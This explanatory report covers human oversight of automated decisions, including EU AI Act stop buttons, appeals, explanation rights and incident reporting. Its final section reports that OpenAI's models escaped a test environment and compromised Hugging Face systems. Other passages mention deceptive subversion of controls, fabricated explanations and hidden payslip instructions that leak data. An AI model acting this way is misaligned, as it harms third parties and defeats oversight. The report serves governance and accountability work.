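Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For benefits systems, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

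Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, but it calls for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They also describe a 2024 technical specification from the standards body ISO that emphasises transferring control between the system and people. In their view, more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

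A stop button can halt a faulty system, but somebody still has to do the work afterwards. An agency could stop the system within a minute and still leave 10,000 people a week without a decision. Article 14 does not specify how many caseworkers the agency must keep, how it should rank the claims or how often it should rehearse.

The safe state also depends on the setting. Pausing a chatbot is usually harmless, but an aircraft in flight has to stay under control until it lands, and a robotaxi that stops in a junction can hold up an ambulance. A benefits system that halts during a payment run may leave some claimants unpaid while its records show that they were paid. Before it buys the system, the agency should ask the supplier to press the stop button during a test payment run, then have caseworkers find out who has been paid and finish the run by hand.

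## Giving affected people a way to appeal

A stop button cannot help someone whose claim the system has already refused by mistake. That person needs an appeal route.

### What a working appeal needs

Suppose a cleaner sends the benefits agency a payslip for €1,200 that covers four weeks. The benefit is for people who earn less than €400 a week, so the cleaner qualifies. The system reads the €1,200 as one week's pay and refuses the claim.

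The refusal letter should say that an AI system made or proposed the decision. Otherwise the cleaner may assume that a caseworker read the payslip and found a real problem. The reasons also have to be specific enough to contest. The cleaner can't check "Your income is too high", but would see the mistake at once if the letter said "we counted €1,200 a week from your payslip of 3 March, and the limit is €400".

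The reviewer needs the original payslip, enough time to read it and the power to change the decision. Even then, reviewers may defer to the system, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they approved a dangerous command. To reduce this risk, the agency can have reviewers decide the claim from the documents before they see the system's result.

The agency also needs a deadline for deciding appeals, such as ten working days, and a way to limit the harm in the meantime. Otherwise, someone could lose their home before winning their appeal. The cleaner could receive a provisional payment until the reviewer decides. In a dispute over a debt, the agency would pause collection.

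Other people will have sent four-weekly payslips. Suppose this fault causes 200 of the 300 wrong refusals each week, and one in ten of those claimants appeals. If reviewers correct only the decisions that are appealed, they help 20 people each week and leave 180 without the benefit. After the first successful appeal, the agency should search its logs for similar claims. If the fault is ten weeks old, it could find 2,000 wrong refusals. Someone at the agency must have authority to reopen those decisions without waiting for each claimant to ask.

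### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

Suppose the system alone decides every claim. If one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals and every appeal succeeds, the agency corrects 30 of the 300 weekly errors and leaves 270 uncorrected, or about 14,000 a year.

Managers might look at the success rate of appeals to judge how often the system is wrong, but this rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose seven correctly refused claimants appeal as well, and lose. The success rate is then 30 out of 37, or 81%, although only 10% of refusals are wrong. A second agency could have the same appeal results with five times as many errors:

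| Each week | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 300 | 1,500 |
| Wrongly refused claimants who appeal and win | 30 | 30 |
| Correctly refused claimants who appeal and lose | 7 | 7 |
| Success rate of appeals | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 270 | 1,470 |

The appeal figures alone cannot distinguish these agencies, so caseworkers also have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If they review 100 a week at each agency for four weeks, they should find about 36 wrong refusals at the first and 198 at the second. That would put the first agency's error rate among unappealed refusals at roughly 6% to 12%.

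Some errors, such as an income figure from a job the claimant has left, do not show in the file, so reviewers should phone some of the claimants in the sample. Reviewers should also check some approvals, because people rarely appeal against a decision to pay them.

### Medicare Advantage and nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage (MA). These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. According to the American Hospital Association's summary of the latest figures, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total.

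KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that 11.5% of denials led to an appeal, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part.

Multiplying the two percentages shows that appeals overturned about 9.3% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. About 3.6 million denials went unappealed. Based on the appeal figures, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one was wrong.

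Even the lower figure counts every overturned denial as a mistake, but some insurers may have changed their decision because a doctor sent better records with the appeal. The figures also cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes a proposed class action against UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used an AI program called nH Predict to deny coverage in breach of members' insurance agreements. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, reports that the families of two deceased members filed the case in 2023. The case concerns post-acute care, which patients need after a hospital stay, and the families allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions.

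UnitedHealth denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum says the tool does not make coverage decisions. Optum describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need and says the lawsuit "has no merit".

The case has moved slowly. A judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026, another judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce some or all of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, shows that the two sides were still arguing before trial over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The allegations remained unproven. A patient who needs rehabilitation this month cannot wait years for a court,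 so the insurer's own appeal process has to work quickly.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency corrects individual decisions but leaves the fault in place, although the scheme used a fixed calculation rather than machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, examined a budget measure that began in 2015 and aimed to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

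The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. This method assumed stable earnings, according to an article on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry. The assumption fails for many people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The student's earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a calculation based on that average gives an entitlement of zero and a debt of $6,500, even though the student reported everything correctly.

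The Commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. In passages reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, it also called the practice "essentially unfair" and criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of placing the onus on recipients. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe a debt, sometimes with evidence of earnings from five or more years before.

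Many people could not do this. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some recipients were unable to answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Officials were supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers that identified them in their records often lapsed.

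Those who did appeal often won. The Canberra Times reports that the Commission found 431 cases, starting in 2016, in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that the debt notices were accurate. Public officials ignored these warnings for years. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept it until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

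The tribunal's 431 cases were few compared with the size of the scheme. The Australian Government's response to the inquiry cites 681,292 reviews under one part of the scheme from early 2017. That is about 1,600 reviews for each case, although the periods differ and not every review led to a debt. The tribunal could correct the debts that came before it, but the department kept using the same method on everyone else.

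The benefits agency could prevent this with a rule that takes the decision away from the managers who run the system. After five successful appeals on the same ground, for instance, the agency would have to stop using the disputed method until an independent lawyer had reviewed it. It should also publish the reasons for successful appeals, without names, so that other claimants and their advisers can use them.

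### Human review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises.

When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public benefits agency is more likely to rely on a law that authorises its decisions. Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards, so the claimant's exact rights depend on which safeguards it contains.

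The Court of Justice of the EU's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result and then claiming that the decision was not "solely" automated. The case concerned scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated and lenders used. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by Mondaq). A claimant could similarly argue that an AI system makes the decision if caseworkers confirm its refusals without reading the files. However, the ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a court might treat a single agency that both produces and uses the result differently.

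Regulators have begun to apply the ruling. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without that person's consent, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The order covered the complainant's own data, so it did not by itself stop the company from scoring other people.

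Article 22 could still change because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that these would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft from the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until they agree on a new law.

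### The right to an explanation

People who want to contest an automated decision also need to know how the system reached it. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated CK a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it supplied suggested that CK was creditworthy.

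The court held that people have a right to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement. One acceptable method might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For the cleaner, the letter could state that the system would have approved the claim if the cleaner's income had been below €400 a week.

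CK's experience also shows why an explanation needs a deadline. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and CK was still trying to enforce that ruling when the EU court gave its judgment in February 2025.

The AI Act adds two rights. The first, in Article 85, lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), requires the authority to take complaints into account in its supervision, but does not entitle the complainant to a new decision. Some people may also have no authority to complain to. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in summer 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for some AI systems.

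Article 86 of the EU AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, lets people ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a caseworker makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not include a right to have the decision changed.

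The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties but left Articles 85 and 86 with their start date of 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 depends on the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk, which apply only from 2 December 2027, so a claimant probably cannot rely on it before then. If the agency's system is already in use by that date and its design does not change significantly, the agency has until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act.

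The Act's duty to tell people about the use of a high-risk system also starts in December 2027. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with significant effects.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European consumer organisation, recommends that deployers explain decisions without waiting to be asked. If a deployer thinks it does not owe an explanation, BEUC wants it to say why within a short, fixed time. BEUC also wants explanations to help people detect breaches of the AI Act, such as poor data or inadequate human oversight. A refusal letter may not be enough for that. The cleaner can check an income figure but cannot check how the supplier validated its model, so an evaluator or authority is better placed to check the validation.

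### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

Appeals take staff time. If each one takes twice as long as an ordinary decision, a caseworker can handle 25 a week. The 37 weekly appeals in the earlier example would take one and a half caseworkers, and the random review of 100 refusals would take two more. If all 300 wrongly refused claimants appealed, along with 70 others, the agency would need about 15 caseworkers. If the system decided claims alone, all 60 caseworkers would be available, which is enough. If caseworkers decided every refusal, only the 12 freed by the rule for duplicate claims would be available, enough for 300 appeals a week. But the agency should then make fewer wrong refusals, provided that caseworkers read the files.

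An agency can also cut its costs by making appeals difficult. Fewer people then appeal, which may look like an improvement even though the agency is still wrongly refusing people. The random review would expose these errors.

Provisional payments might encourage people to file hopeless appeals. At €200 a week, an appeal that takes two weeks would pay €400 even if the claimant loses. The seven losing appeals in the example would cost €2,800 a week, but 300 would cost €120,000. Reviewers could reject obvious duplicates within a day or two, and the agency could limit provisional payments to people with no other income. A short deadline also reduces the incentive, because a hopeless appeal that took ten weeks would pay €2,000.

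Detailed reasons could also teach people how to cheat. This is a weak objection to disclosing an income limit already in the benefit rules, but a stronger one to disclosing how fraud checks work, because a criminal who knows exactly what triggers an investigation can avoid it. The agency could withhold those triggers from the letter and show them to an independent reviewer, while still telling the claimant which facts are in dispute.

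Suppliers may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their personal data if this would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Most claimants will not need the secret part. The cleaner, for example, needs the income figure and the limit, which do not belong to the supplier.

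Checking whether an explanation is true can be harder. A language model asked to justify a refusal may produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the result. The agency can test the stated reason by changing the cleaner's weekly income from €1,200 to €300 and running the claim again. If the system still refuses the claim, the reason in the letter was wrong or incomplete.

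## Reporting incidents to authorities

The benefits agency can correct its own wrong refusals, but another agency may have bought the same system and be making the same mistake without knowing it. An authority that learns of the fault can warn the second agency, demand a repair or take the system off the market. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists early warning as the first purpose of incident reporting.

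### What counts as an incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm has to happen. The public AI Incident Database accepts alleged "harm or near harm" events, according to Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of human rights or damage to property. It calls an event that could lead to harm an "AI hazard".

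The AI Act does not define "incident", and its definition of a serious incident is open to interpretation. One example of an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure in the European Commission's draft is the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, whether the loss was reportable under this heading could therefore depend on whether the hospital had a working backup.

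The harm can also be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a wrongful refusal can count even if a caseworker confirmed it. The draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, so a supplier might blame the caseworker for not reading the file, but that would be a weak defence because the Act requires overseers to watch for automation bias.

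The Act requires harm to health, property or the environment to be serious, but it sets no such requirement for breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The Commission reads the Act more narrowly. Its draft guidance would make a breach reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The draft gives no number for "large scale", and a court could reject the Commission's reading because guidance cannot change the law.

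### From the first signal to the final report

An organisation first has to notice that something is wrong. Automated monitors can detect a sudden rise in refusals, but people reported 38.3% of the incidents in the analysis of AI cloud services mentioned earlier. An agency that relied on monitors alone might learn of such cases late or not at all. Discrimination is especially easy to miss because the system can run normally, with a steady overall error rate. The agency therefore needs a phone number and an online form for caseworkers, claimants and advice centres, and someone to read the messages every day. That person should record when each message arrived, because legal deadlines often start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident.

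Before anyone attempts a repair, staff should preserve the evidence by suspending any automatic deletion and copying the logs, the affected claims, the prompt, the settings and the model version. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need organisational records, such as approvals and documented assumptions about risk, because the cause may be a management decision. The copies will contain personal details, so only the investigators should be able to open them.

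Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. In the Commission's draft, a software update, a changed setting or an overwritten training dataset can all count as alterations. The article does not require the provider to wait for permission after informing the authorities, so early notice also lets it start repairs sooner. Meanwhile, the deployer can limit the harm by giving the work to people, which leaves the faulty model unchanged.

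The next step is to grade the incident's severity, which determines the reporting deadline. Staff ask what harm has occurred, how many people it affects, whether it is continuing and whether anyone can reverse it. They compare the answers with each legal threshold. If they cannot yet tell which of two categories applies, they should work to the shorter deadline. The draft takes this approach to disruptions of critical infrastructure. The provider should submit an initial report if it is still unclear after two days whether the disruption is irreversible.

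One event can require reports to several authorities. For example, if hidden instructions in a payslip make the benefits system reveal other claimants' addresses, the agency may have to report a personal data breach under the GDPR. If the attacker exploited a flaw in the supplier's product, the supplier must also send an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Some overlaps between reporting duties reduce the number of reports required. Under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, the organisations it covers must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. In its draft, the Commission says that bodies with this duty, including some central government bodies, need to report only one type of incident under the AI Act, breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission leaves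 other overlaps for later guidance. The agency should prepare a list of authorities, contacts and deadlines before an incident occurs.

Article 73 allows the first report to be incomplete where necessary to report in time, with a complete report to follow. The agency and its supplier should mark each statement as confirmed, suspected or unknown. This makes mistakes easier to correct later and stops the authority from treating an early guess about the cause as a finding.

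After the first report, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the draft, the provider should answer the authority's messages within 24 hours. The complete report should give the cause, the number of people affected, the repair and the evidence that the repair works. Article 73 sets no deadline for this report, so the agency should set one in its contract with the supplier.

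### Four reporting duties compared

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The provider | A national market surveillance authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
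| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's provider | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The frontier developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
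| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, as California defines it | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

The reporting periods in Article 73 are maximums. A provider has to report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If somebody has died, the provider has to report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

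Article 73 covers fewer deaths and injuries than the table suggests, because other EU laws deal with some products. For AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a hospital's sepsis alarm that counts as a medical device missed a patient who then died, the death would therefore fall under device law. Motor vehicles also have their own rules, so Article 73 would not cover a fatal robotaxi crash in the EU.

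The two US laws concern frontier models and catastrophic risks. California's law, which Sidhu and colleagues set out, has four triggers. Three require harm:

- death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- death or injury that results from losing control of a model.

The fourth applies before anyone is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

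The final version of New York's law uses California's definition. An earlier version would have required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the 72-hour reporting duty will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If such a developer learned of a critical safety incident on a Monday morning, its report would be due in New York by Thursday morning and, usually, in California 12 days later. Sending both states the same first report by Thursday would be simplest.

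Neither state's law would cover 300 wrongly refused benefit claims a week, even if the system ran on a frontier model.

### Who decides that an incident is serious?

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models applies to the most powerful ones, which the AI Act describes as posing systemic risk. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's position is that reporting does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though companies may worry that a report will count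 against them.

Companies still make the first judgement about whether an incident is serious enough to report. In September 2026, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

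The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to a news report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission would have less need to ask how many incidents there were if it received complete reports. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments are demanding change.

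### When Article 73 takes effect

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the main duties for benefits systems and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It did not change Article 73 or its start date, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

In practice, it probably binds hardly anyone yet because, like Article 86, it depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. This conclusion is inferred from the two sets of dates, since the regulation does not address the point directly. The regulation clearly postponed the deployer's duty to pass on news of a serious incident, which is in a separate article.

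The grace period until 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use also applies to incident reporting. An agency that launched a benefits system in November 2027 and did not change its design could therefore go more than two and a half years without a duty under the Act to report serious incidents.

The regulation also redirects some providers' reports from national authorities to the AI Office. This usually applies when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. After receiving a report, the AI Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

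The European Commission does not appear to have published its final guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Organisations can use the draft to prepare, though its details may change. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems already in use, including a template for the monitoring plan.

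### Discriminatory refusals at the benefits agency

Suppose the agency introduces a redesigned system on 13 March 2028, so the Act's duties apply in full. On Monday 5 June, an adviser at a legal advice centre phones to say that the agency has refused several clients whose surnames are common in one region abroad. The clients all seem to qualify. Nobody at the agency had noticed, because the overall rate of wrong refusals was still 3%.

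Staff check 200 recent claims from people with such surnames and find that the agency wrongly refused 24, or 12%. The rate for everyone else is about 2.5%, which would mean only five wrongful refusals in 200 claims. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance. If 500 people in this group claim each week, the agency wrongly refuses about 60 of them, and around 720 have lost a benefit in the 12 weeks since the launch. Caseworkers had confirmed the refusals because the reasons looked plausible. The agency's lawyers conclude the same day that the pattern is unlawful discrimination.

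Counting from the agency's discovery, the dates would be:

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 June | Agency | It copies the evidence. Caseworkers decide all proposed refusals from the documents, without seeing the system's result. |
| By Tuesday 6 June | Agency | It informs the supplier, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. |
| By Wednesday 7 June | Supplier | It reports to the authority if the incident is also a widespread infringement. |
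| By Tuesday 20 June | Supplier | Otherwise, it must have sent its first report by now. |
| Within seven days of receiving the report | Authority | It takes appropriate measures. |
| No fixed date | Supplier | It sends the complete report. |

The Act requires deployers to inform others "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft. The authority must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and must notify the Commission at once.

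The two-day deadline applies to a widespread infringement, which involves people in several EU countries. If the supplier sold the same system to agencies in three member states and it discriminates in all three, the supplier may have to report by Wednesday instead of 20 June. The agency cannot see whether other countries are affected, so it should ask the supplier about other customers in its first message.

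If the supplier does not answer within 24 hours, the draft transfers the provider's duties to the agency. The agency would then have to report on time and investigate a model whose workings it cannot inspect. To avoid this, the agency's contract should name an emergency contact at the supplier and guarantee access to technical information.

If the supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, it reports the incident to the AI Office. The agency still informs the national authority, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are the provider or belong to its group. When the supplier reports to the AI Office, the agency's notice may be the quickest way for the authority in the claimants' country to learn of the incident.

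If the supplier wants to send a corrected model on Tuesday evening, it first has to tell the authority, because the update could affect the evidence about the cause. It should also keep a working copy of the old model so that investigators can run the same claims through both versions.

By Tuesday, the agency can confirm the 24 wrong refusals among the 200 claims it checked, but it can only estimate the total, at 720. It may suspect that the system uses surnames directly, but a related feature, such as the layout of foreign documents, could produce the same pattern. To test this, the supplier can rerun claims on the preserved copy with only the surname changed.

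It would also be unclear when the reporting period starts. Article 73 counts its days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, while the draft refers to the provider's knowledge. If only the supplier's knowledge matters and it learns of the incident on 6 June, its deadline moves to 21 June. It may also be unclear whether 720 people count as "a large scale", but the draft's examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, so this case probably qualifies. The agency should report it in any event, since an unnecessary report does little harm compared with leaving the fault in place elsewhere.

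Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the claimants. The agency should search its logs for everyone the fault may have affected, reopen their claims and explain what happened, all without waiting for the complete report.

### Whether to report near misses

Suppose a fault puts the wrong address on one decision letter a week, and a clerk catches 49 out of 50. On average, about a year will pass before one of these letters reaches a stranger. If the law counts only actual harm as a reportable incident, the authority will receive no reports in that time, although the clerk will have caught about 49 letters.

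Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk fields already use near misses formally to detect problems. AI has no widely adopted equivalent. California's reporting trigger for deceptive models covers only one narrow kind of near miss.

The main objection to reporting near misses is the number of reports. If caseworkers catch all 300 wrong refusals each week, the agency has 15,600 near misses a year. At half an hour per form, the paperwork would take 150 hours a week, the working time of nearly four caseworkers. An authority that received so many forms from every agency could easily overlook the important ones. Staff may also hide near misses if they expect blame.

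Reporting each fault once would remove most of this burden. If one kind of misread payslip causes 200 of the 300 wrong refusals, the agency can send a single report with the weekly count and update it if the number changes. This requires a rule for when two failures count as the same incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The same problem arises when one model causes harm through many separate deployments.

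The law could also limit the reporting duty to near misses in which one last safeguard, or luck, prevented a serious incident. The misaddressed letters might qualify because only a single clerk kept a claimant's private details from reaching a stranger. A random error that two separate checks would have caught could stay in the agency's own records.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

Reports are more useful if different countries record the same facts. If one country's form records the type of harm and another's records only the type of software, nobody can count how often benefits systems discriminate in the two countries combined. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework lists 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The OECD intends it as a global benchmark, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and the European Commission wants reporting under the AI Act to follow it where possible.

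The framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase that builds on this definition but would make reports mandatory for near misses as well as incidents. The standard components of a report are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. An extra field could state whether the harm happened or only nearly happened, so a common form would not require prior agreement on the definition.

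However, a long form may lead staff to delay the warning or guess at questions they cannot answer. On 6 June, the agency in the example could answer only some of the 29 questions. A short first form would allow a prompt warning, and the complete report could then cover the full set of criteria. The short form would be enough for most near misses.

### Reporting arrangements in 24 countries

Most governments in a World Internet Conference review of 24 countries are not ready to use such reports. The November 2026 review found that fewer than 30% of the countries, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It examined 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI using public information up to 31 August 2026, so it could have missed arrangements that governments keep confidential. The World Internet Conference also cautions against treating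 the sample as a ranking or drawing conclusions about other countries.

Legal duties to report AI incidents are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's duty came later, and New York's has not yet taken effect.

The World Internet Conference also found clear gaps in what happens after a report, including emergency response, learning from reviews and sharing information across borders. If a supplier sold the same benefits system in five countries and only two had a working reporting scheme, agencies in the other three would depend on the supplier for a warning. Every agency's contract should therefore require the supplier to tell all its customers about a serious incident at any of them, even where no law requires it.

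## Investigating a serious incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

After an incident report alerts an authority to a failure, investigators still need to establish what happened, why, whom it affected, what must change and who will check the change. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models left their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Both companies have published a lot about the incident, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI for most of the evidence about its models.

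### From the first warning to the Commission's questions

Most of the dates up to August come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices unauthorised activity by an agent. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails. It repairs the service and resumes the tests. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
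| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach. |
| 19–20 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it links its own models to the breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement. |
| On or after 20 July | OpenAI notifies the EU's AI Office. |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings, and the outside investigators publish theirs. |
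| By 7 September | The European Commission has sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. |
| By 14 October | The AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. |
| November | The Commission asks both companies for more details. |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want investigators to ask whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. In this case they should have warned OpenAI, which had more than five weeks between the late May warning and the incident of 5 July. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the earlier activity was. They let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

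Investigators also need exact dates because a true statement can mislead. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents and three days after the public announcement, but someone reading only the statement might conclude that OpenAI caught the attack in progress. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it became aware of the issue only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

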